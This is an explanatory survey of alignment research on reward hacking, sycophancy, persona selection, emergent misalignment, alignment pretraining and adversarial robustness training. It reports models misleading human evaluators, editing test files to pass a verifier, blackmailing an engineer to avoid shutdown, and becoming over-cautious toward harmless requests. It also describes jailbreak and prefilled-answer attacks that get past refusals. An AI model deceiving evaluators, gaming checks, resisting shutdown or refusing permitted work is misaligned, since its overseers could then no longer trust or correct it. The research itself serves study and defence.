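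People also reward wrong answers when they can't tell that the answers are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training exploits this, using standard rewards and 150 hours of human evaluation. After RLHF, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24% on questions about long passages and by 18% on programming problems.

A judge's mistakes can make a model's errors harder to catch even while the model becomes more accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, a quarter are wrong but convincing, and a quarter are obviously wrong. The judge gives a score of 1 to the right and the convincing answers and 0 to the rest. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the optimal policy raises accuracy from 50% to 67%, but almost all the remaining answers are wrong but convincing. An evaluator who notices only the obvious errors would have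 caught half of all errors before training and would catch almost none afterward.

The starting model could already produce these convincing errors, but they become so dominant only because the judge can't tell them from correct answers. A program used as the judge can have the same weakness. For example, models trained with RLVR learned to pass VARL's flawed verifier by editing the test file. More training against the same judge makes the problem worse, so researchers have tried to improve the judge.

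### Training the judge to resist attacks

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacker to find a reward model's errors before the policy does. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker to produce answers that the target reward model scores above the starting model's average but a second reward model scores very low. They then add about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each labelling an ordinary answer as better than the attacker's, and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

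A reward model can have serious errors that ordinary RLHF rarely reaches. The attacker found strange failures in leading reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded text without punctuation. In human evaluation, the attacks succeeded 100%, 83% and 79% of the time respectively. Policies that had simply trained for too long against the same reward models succeeded only 18–24% of the time. In a synthetic test, such policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

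With the retrained reward model, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. Their best performance rose only slightly in the synthetic test, so the main benefit was longer training without reward hacking. The process took three times as much compute. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a poor guide to how well a judge withstands optimisation.

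Bukharin and colleagues measured this benefit in training steps, not in KL divergence from the reference model. In the 2022 experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, two to three times as many steps would produce four to nine times the KL divergence. The increase was probably smaller in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, because their RLHF objective included a KL penalty.

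Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, alter existing answers instead of training an attacker to write new ones. They swap words, misspell them, insert unrelated sentences and slightly change the numbers that represent each token inside the network. Their training penalises the reward model if an edited answer scores higher than the original. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, so they combined several. Using the resulting reward models in RLHF reduced reward hacking and produced better-aligned policies.

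Neither method is likely to remove sycophancy that comes from people's own preferences. Adv-RM finds errors by looking for disagreement between two reward models, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss an answer that both models wrongly score highly. If both models learned from people who like being agreed with, they may share that bias.

A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from an answer's score when it agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the example where agreeing answers score 0.2 higher, that penalty is 0.2. Applying it requires a reliable detector of such agreement, which the policy might learn to evade.

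### Common habits and rare exploits

The best explanation for agreeing with users and backing down under pressure is that models pick up these tendencies from text, including instruction data and other assistants' answers, and a judge then amplifies or reduces them. Gibberish, missing punctuation and excessive length are better explained by optimisation against a judge that makes mistakes. The same explanation fits the increase in convincing wrong answers, although there the mistakes can be in the human labels as well as in the reward model.

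The distinction affects how much protection a KL penalty gives. Raising agreement with a false belief from 30% to 76% takes a divergence of only 0.45 nats, while raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one half takes 9.7 nats. A penalty strong enough to keep a policy away from rare exploits can therefore still let it become much more sycophantic.

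## Where does an assistant's character come from?

An assistant's character probably starts from the characters its model learned to imitate in pretraining, and post-training then selects and adjusts one of them. Adding text about well-behaved AI systems before post-training can improve the finished assistant, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how far the improvement spreads. In OpenAI's test, the improvement disappeared when the model had to carry out tasks instead of answering questions. Reinforcement learning can also change an assistant's character directly.

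### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas (including real people, fictional characters and AI systems), and then learns in post-training a more detailed version of one of them, called the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this theory in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit earlier writers with the basic idea.

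Predicting a story well requires some representation of what its characters believe and want. For example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. The Assistant is another such character, whose lines the model predicts when it continues a dialogue with a user. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author. On this view, calling the Assistant honest describes a character, as calling David ambitious does, and needn't mean that the network has goals of its own.

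The theory predicts how the effects of narrow training will spread. If a model trains on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would give that answer. A strict version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $c$ is a possible character for the Assistant, $P(c)$ is the probability the model gave that character before training, and $P(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that that character would give the answer $y$. Marks and colleagues think this version is too strong, but it is simple enough to work through with numbers.

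### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The models' answers in unrelated conversations then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour.

Helpful programmers rarely put security holes in code unasked, so an answer that does this is evidence of a different character. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is helpful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious character would write insecure code in half of its answers, and a helpful one in 1%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 34% after one insecure answer and 96% after two. Real fine-tuning is much more gradual and would also raise the probability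 of other characters, such as a careless or sarcastic one.

Rewording the training prompt, a technique called inoculation prompting, can prevent this. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, a helpful character might supply it as readily as a malicious one. If both would do so 90% of the time, supplying it is not evidence either way, and the probability of malice stays at 1%. In experiments that Marks and colleagues cite, models trained on the same insecure code with such a request in the prompt did not become broadly misaligned.

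The theory also covers stranger cases. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Training can also change the Assistant by describing its behaviour rather than demonstrating it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin speaking German.

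Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger when fine-tuning caused emergent misalignment. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made an existing representation more active rather than built a new one.

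### Traces of pretraining in the assistant

Assistants sometimes talk as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Post-training probably did not reward such statements, but they are normal for the people who wrote the pretraining text.

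Stereotypes about AI also appear in the Assistant's behaviour. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. This shows which goal the model associates with a secretive AI, but not that the Assistant normally has a secret goal, since the phrase had already given it one.

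Some of the evidence comes from comparing the internal activity of base models and assistants. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Base models have the same direction, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for when in pretraining such directions appear. They gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B descriptions of a harmful or harmless character called Alex and had the model continue the text. The difference in average activity between the two cases gave them a direction for evil. Adding it to the network's activity during generation makes the output more evil, and the same method works for other traits.

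Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo's pretraining. They kept changing afterwards, and the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining (1 means identical), but the earliest ones still worked on the fully post-trained assistant. They appeared long before midtraining, so the instructions in the midtraining data can't be their source. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results.

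Traits appeared at different times, and humour was barely detectable even by the end of pretraining. DPO reduced the effect of the evil and sycophantic directions more than any other stage. This effect measures how easily someone can push a model towards a trait by altering its internal activity, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that DPO made OLMo 3 give in to users more often. It also doesn't show where a trait's normal level comes from, because a model can represent a cruel character in detail and still rarely act like one.

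### What the theory may leave out

Marks and colleagues list several observations that at first don't seem to fit the theory well. Assistants make mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Strings of apparent nonsense can make some models comply with harmful requests, although they would not persuade any plausible character.

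One theory explains a model's inhuman behaviour as the network simulating the Assistant badly, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write characters who get it wrong. This is reasonable for arithmetic slips. But if we treat every inhuman behaviour as a failed simulation of a human-like character, it becomes hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

Other observations are harder to reconcile with the idea that a post-trained model is still only a predictor of text. In one test, the user says that a coin flip will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water. The researchers had the model continue the user's message instead of replying as the Assistant. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1%. Over many versions of the test,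 the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. Post-training had therefore affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or that the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

Views on where an assistant's character comes from range between two extremes. At one, the network is an agent with alien goals that only plays the part of the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. In between, the network might learn a simple rule for switching characters. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to simulate a character who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the assistant as a whole deceives the user, although none of its characters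 is lying.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the theory to be fairly complete. Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, and reusing characters learned in pretraining is an easy way to do well in it. They expect the first reason to weaken as reinforcement learning grows. Networks trained from scratch to play Go pursue goals without having learned any human characters, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas. The controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning built new procedures give some evidence for this concern, although those procedures solved puzzles and were not character traits. Developers expanded post-training a great deal in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory's predictions getting worse.

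### Pretraining on text about AI

If the Assistant draws on characters in the pretraining text, changing how that text portrays AI should change the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

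The researchers trained one of the four models on ordinary web text. For the second, they used keywords to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction about an AI facing a high-stakes decision. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

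In the test, each model took the role of an AI assistant and chose between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either have it share the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Tice and colleagues call a base model's mix of aligned and misaligned choices its alignment prior. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

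| Text about AI | Questions covered by documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect than filtering. They often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained hardly any such decisions. Documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, and none on questions they didn't cover. Ordinary web text may already contain so many stories about dangerous AI that adding more has little effect.

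The test format limits what we can conclude from these scores. The researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for every covered question, so a model could do well by memorising which action the AI took. The questions without such documents are better evidence, but they also offer only two options, and the aligned one may be easy for a model to pick out after training on millions of similar stories. Choosing an action from a list is also much easier than taking it during a long task, which models of this size can't do reliably.

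#### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 pairs of answers. This did not erase the difference made by the earlier training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

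Unexpectedly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI started out worse than the ordinary model but ended up better after post-training, though not as good as the model trained on text about aligned AI. Post-training reduced the ordinary model's odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about 1.6. The same factor would have taken the misaligned-AI model from 51% to about 40%, above the 34% the ordinary model reached. So a model's starting probabilities aren't enough to predict how post-training will change it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text about bad behaviour represents that behaviour more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress.

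In several settings, post-training made the model trained on text about aligned AI slightly worse. The safety examples in SFT and DPO mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or toxic content, and rarely an AI that might deceive its developers or seek power. Training on them may have weakened what the model had learned about deception and power-seeking.

Adding documents about aligned AI late worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, models trained on these documents from the start chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. When the researchers added the documents only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end, the rate was 15.2%, and they used about a tenth as much synthetic text. Some late additions of documents about misaligned AI made the post-trained model worse, whereas including them throughout did not.

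Each result comes from a single training run, and average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning.

### A larger test with reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result in a setup closer to a commercial pipeline. Korbak and colleagues took a pretrained model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

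Of the three models tested on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the one trained on documents about aligned AI did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions that the documents didn't cover.

In chat, the models no longer ranked in that order. The seven tests covered deception, harmful advice and OpenAI's rules for its models, among other things. The two models trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AI got similar scores on five of them. The model trained on documents about aligned AI was less likely to blackmail someone, but the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every test, both matched or beat the model trained on neither set of documents.

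Agentic tests give the model a task to carry out, often with tools. The tests here measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming problems. Results varied by test, but on average the three models did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning, which contained no safety examples, had a larger effect on the chat and agentic results than the choice of documents did.

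#### How far the two studies conflict

In a published reply, Tice points out that the differences on the multiple-choice questions survived a lot of reinforcement learning, and that both kinds of document helped on a few agentic tests close to their subject matter. But Tice accepts that most of the benefit probably came from making ideas about alignment more salient to the model rather than from giving it a particular character to play. The team had made the documents in about three days to answer a narrow question, so better ones might do more.

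This explanation fits poorly with the persona selection model. If the Assistant were based on the AI characters in the model's training data, stories about treacherous AI should have made it behave worse in conversation, but they didn't. The theory can explain this if training on stories about bad characters helps post-training steer the model away from them. That would also explain why Tice and colleagues' model trained on text about misaligned AI ended up better than their ordinary one. But the theory didn't predict this.

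The two studies differ in several ways, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Tice and colleagues' main models were trained on 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents spread throughout training, while OpenAI's model was trained on 340 million, all after pretraining. Timing probably doesn't fully explain the different results, because the documents Tice and colleagues added late still worked well after SFT and DPO. Those late additions used about 500 million tokens in models that had been trained on only 550 billion. A model like o4-mini has probably been trained on far more, so 340 million tokens would be a much smaller share of its training.

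The post-training and the tests also differed. On the questions both groups used, they found effects in the same direction. OpenAI's results therefore cast doubt more on how far the effect generalises than on whether it exists.

### Values that fade and values that last

A value taught through documents may not survive ordinary fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals as the value to teach because developers rarely train for it, so other training was less likely to confuse the results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents in which institutions treat animal welfare as part of good decision-making. For comparison, they trained another copy on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs about animals.

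On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents about animals scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The comparison favours the documents because they were much longer and contained 27 times as many relevant tokens. The model trained on them also showed more compassion towards people than a control model trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned people.

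The researchers then fine-tuned both models on unrelated instructions. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which is no real difference. The gap closed partly because the weaker model improved. The extra training may have made it better at answering this kind of question.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they started from a model that had already been through instruction tuning. That can't be the full explanation, because in another of their experiments they started from the base model, and ordinary SFT still greatly reduced compassion, whereas a form of reinforcement learning did not. The number of documents could matter more, since Tice and colleagues used thousands of times as many.

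#### Giving the assistant a voice in pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further than adding stories about AI by inserting comments in the future assistant's voice into the pretraining text. Another language model was given a set of principles, called a constitution, and added first-person comments to about 10% of the documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and discussed the preceding text in light of the constitution. A special token marked the change of speaker, and the finished assistant's answers began with the same token.

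The researchers pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model's data included the comments throughout pretraining, another's included the same comments only in the final stage, and others' included none. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on answers written in the style of the comments.

They tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and has to decide whether to report them. The model trained on comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model trained on them late. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two ranked learning and creativity highest.

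Late comments were enough to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, though how long this resistance lasts is a separate question. For the dilemmas, timing seems to have mattered much more than it did for Tice and colleagues. This may be because their late documents described the very situations in the test questions, while the comments had to affect choices in situations they never mentioned, which may take more training on more kinds of text. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Tice and colleagues' models were larger.

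Post-training also had to match the pretraining data. When Minder and colleagues replaced their SFT answers with ordinary ones, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. They call the connection between the character in pretraining and the finished assistant "persona binding". They also removed every SFT example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model trained on comments from the start still cited those articles at 21% of its normal rate, while the ordinary model never did. Some of what the assistant expressed must therefore have come from pretraining alone.

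These results support a version of persona selection in which a character's traits appear only after post-training has selected that character. They come from multiple-choice tests scored by the probability the model assigned to each option, because models this small often hedge in free-form answers. Minder and colleagues did not test whether the character persists through reinforcement learning.

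### Teaching a model its own specification

Developers have started to train models on documents that describe how those models should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down.

They think the cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat, so in a scenario with tools and a dramatic plot, the model reverted to behaving as its pretraining text suggests an AI would. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one such scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude. This suggests that the training had improved the character called Claude more than AI characters in general.

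Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar scenarios helped less than expected, reducing misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma worked equally well, with about a twenty-eighth as much data, even though the assistant never had to act in them. If training changes the Assistant's character, it makes sense that reasons transfer better than actions, because many kinds of character might take the right action once.

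Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and alignment kept improving during that stage.

That seems to conflict with OpenAI's results, but the reinforcement learning was different. According to a summary by the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic's test used environments aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's used mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. Good character may last longer when the next stage keeps rewarding it. The documents were also different. Anthropic's described the model's own intended character and the reasons behind it, while OpenAI's were stories about unrelated AI systems.

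Google DeepMind had more trouble with midtraining. Its researchers used what Li and colleagues call model spec midtraining, in which a model trains on documents about its intended values before it learns to chat. They wrote a list of traits and generated forum threads, emails and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has these traits. They then trained Gemini 3 Flash on these documents, on conversations that showed the traits, or on both.

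The conversations improved behaviour on all four alignment tests, while the documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations. The team needed many weeks to get any benefit from the documents, and early versions badly damaged the model's abilities. Models trained on those versions could list the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation. So a model can learn facts about the Assistant without the Assistant's behaviour changing, although in the simple case of Pangolin speaking German, the behaviour did change.

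The conversations had problems too. The team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible by itself, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification even of clear requests, such as "What is 1+1?".

### Changing character with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can improve character broadly too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the answer. A second model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

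The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and it averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on 3 evaluations. In a stricter experiment, a model whose extra conversations were all about health still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code.

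This is like emergent misalignment in reverse, since narrow training on good behaviour spread to other areas. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the model trained on all the traits held up better when they later fine-tuned it on unsafe medical answers. Tice and colleagues had looked for similar protection in models trained on documents about aligned AI and found none.

The persona selection model can explain the spread, because a character who is careful and truthful about medicine is likely to be so elsewhere. But the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning selected a character from pretraining or built new traits, because both models started from the same point, with the same pretraining. The data also give only modest support to the idea that one underlying character governs everything. Across OpenAI's models, the average rank correlation between different alignment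 evaluations was 0.11, so a model that did well on one was only slightly more likely to do well on another.

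## Does training against attacks remove a behaviour or only suppress it?

Training against attacks mostly suppresses a behaviour. Attacks become harder to find and succeed less often, but a little further training can often bring the behaviour back, with far too few examples to teach it from scratch. Leaving the relevant text out of pretraining works much better for specific knowledge, although the model can still use that knowledge if a prompt supplies it. How well a model's tendency to refuse survives later training also depends on the text used at the end of pretraining, even when tests before the later training show no difference between models.

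### Finding failures and training on them

Adversarial training in its older sense, in which developers repeatedly train a model on the failures an attacker finds, has the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\Big[\max_{a \in A} L_\theta(a(x), y)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an acceptable answer and $L_\theta$ is the model's loss on that answer. The attacker chooses the change $a$ that makes the loss as high as possible, and training lowers the loss that results.

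The set $A$ contains only the changes that the attacker can find. Suppose a filter should block stories in which someone gets hurt, and the attacker writes about fights but never about accidents. Training can then remove every failure on fights, reducing the attacker's success rate to zero, while the filter still misses as many accidents as before.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a filter of this kind for a model that continued short stories. Contractors looked for injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers retrained it on those examples. After three rounds, the average time to find a new failure had risen from 20 to 44 minutes, or from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool. If people find failures more or less at random, the retrained filter had about half as many failures for them to find. The training did not eliminate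 failures, though the remaining ones tended to be less blatant.

Ordinary testing would not have shown this improvement. The original and final filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in stories that were not written to fool them.

### Training attacker and defender together

An attacker that keeps learning can explore a wider range of attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker turns a seed request into a new prompt, the defender answers it, and a judge scores the result. Half of the seed requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those, so it can't score well by refusing everything.

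In the idealised version of the game, the judge's score $r$ is negative for a harmful answer and zero for a plain refusal. The attacker $\pi_A$ tries to lower the score and the defender $\pi_D$ tries to raise it:

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid a)}\,[r(a, y)]$$

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could always get zero by refusing everything, so at equilibrium its average score is at least zero. If some prompt led to a score below that average, the attacker would switch to it, so no prompt can lead to a negative score.

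The guarantee covers only what the judge counts as safe, and it holds only at an equilibrium, which real training may never reach. It also requires the attacker and defender to have exactly opposite goals. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that in practice they don't, and trains them as separate models, each with its own reward.

The table shows how different kinds of training changed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The attacks and the seed requests both come from the WildJailbreak collection. The last column is the share of ordinary conversations in which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4o's.

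| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Conversations won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Attacker and defender together | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus SFT on ordinary requests | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Together, plus SFT on ordinary requests | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Training the two together clearly helped. But without the extra SFT the model became much worse at conversation, and with it more attacks succeeded.

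The main result, a reduction of up to 95% in successful attacks, applies to plain harmful requests, which rarely succeeded even before the training. Their success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. For an attacker that planned over several turns, the success rate against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell only from 76% to 66%.

Joint training also produced more varied attacks. When the defender stayed fixed, 86.3% of the attacker's prompts used the same tactic, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when both sides trained. Variety seems to help the defender. *CHASE* (2026) reports that a defender trained on attacks discovered by reinforcement learning resisted five other kinds of attack, while an otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family of attacks did not.

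Even so, many attacks still succeed after joint training. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains AI agents this way, the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original defender and 49.8% against the final one. *DACE* (2026) identifies two common faults in such systems. The attacker settles into a few successful strategies, and the defender gets worse at handling earlier attacks, much as Gao and colleagues' Turing-test discriminator got worse at detecting the output of earlier generators. The proposed remedy includes replaying old attacks during training.

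### Attacking the network's activations

Latent adversarial training doesn't need prompts that cause failures. The attacker changes the numbers inside the network directly, as if some unknown prompt had put the network in that state. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the network as two parts. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns a prompt into internal activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns those into an answer. Training minimises

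$$\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the answer the developer wants. The attacker chooses the disturbance $\delta_i$, up to a fixed size. In the older, untargeted form, it makes the wanted answer as unlikely as possible. In the targeted form that Sheshadri and colleagues introduce, it makes a particular unwanted answer $\tilde{y}_i$ as likely as possible:

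$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\; \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

They combined this with similar changes to the numbers that represent each input token. On Llama 3 8B, five kinds of attack succeeded 1–14% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 0–7% after the combined method. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama 2 7B, the method made the model about as robust as a leading form of adversarial training on prompts did, and used roughly 700 times less compute.

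An attacker that can set activations freely may also create states that no real prompt would produce, and training against those could make a model too cautious. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, its compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no loss of compliance in Llama 3 8B, but GPT-4 wrote their harmless requests, which may have been easier to recognise as harmless.

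#### Relearning from two examples

Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent adversarial training for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. They tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity. They then retrained each model repeatedly on two examples of the material it was supposed to have lost.

One common unlearning method lowered the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4% (guessing would give 25%), and retraining on the two examples raised it to 63.0%. Adding latent adversarial training lowered the score further, to 26.9%, but retraining still raised it to 55.4%. Across two unlearning methods and both subjects, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it.

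Two examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The smaller recovery may mean that latent adversarial training removed some of it or only suppressed it more thoroughly. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support removal but do not confirm it. They also note that hidden behaviours trained into a model can survive ordinary adversarial training.

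### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusals are a simpler case because researchers can see where in an answer the training has its effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B the same harmful answers to 330 requests. They then measured the KL divergence between the predictions of each chat model and its base model at each token. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest, and by the middle of a harmful answer the two models predicted nearly the same continuation.

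A base model can already continue a refusal that has been started for it. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat model started its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests just by making such openings likely.

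The probability of a harmful answer $h$ shows why this is fragile:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor. If something then gets the model past the first token, the training does little to prevent the rest. When an answer already contained five tokens of harmful text, the Llama 2 chat model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

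Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. In SFT, people don't write examples in which the assistant starts to help with a harmful request and then stops. In RLHF, the judge scores only what the policy writes, so a policy that always opens with a refusal never gets a low score for what it would have written if it had opened differently.

The RLHF objective itself doesn't favour shallow training. Suppose that a base model partway through a harmful answer breaks off and refuses 1% of the time, and that refusing earns 1 point more reward than finishing the answer. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of refusing at that point by about 22,000, so it would refuse more than 99% of the time. A real algorithm never reaches this optimum, because the policy stops producing harmful openings before it has learned to recover from them.

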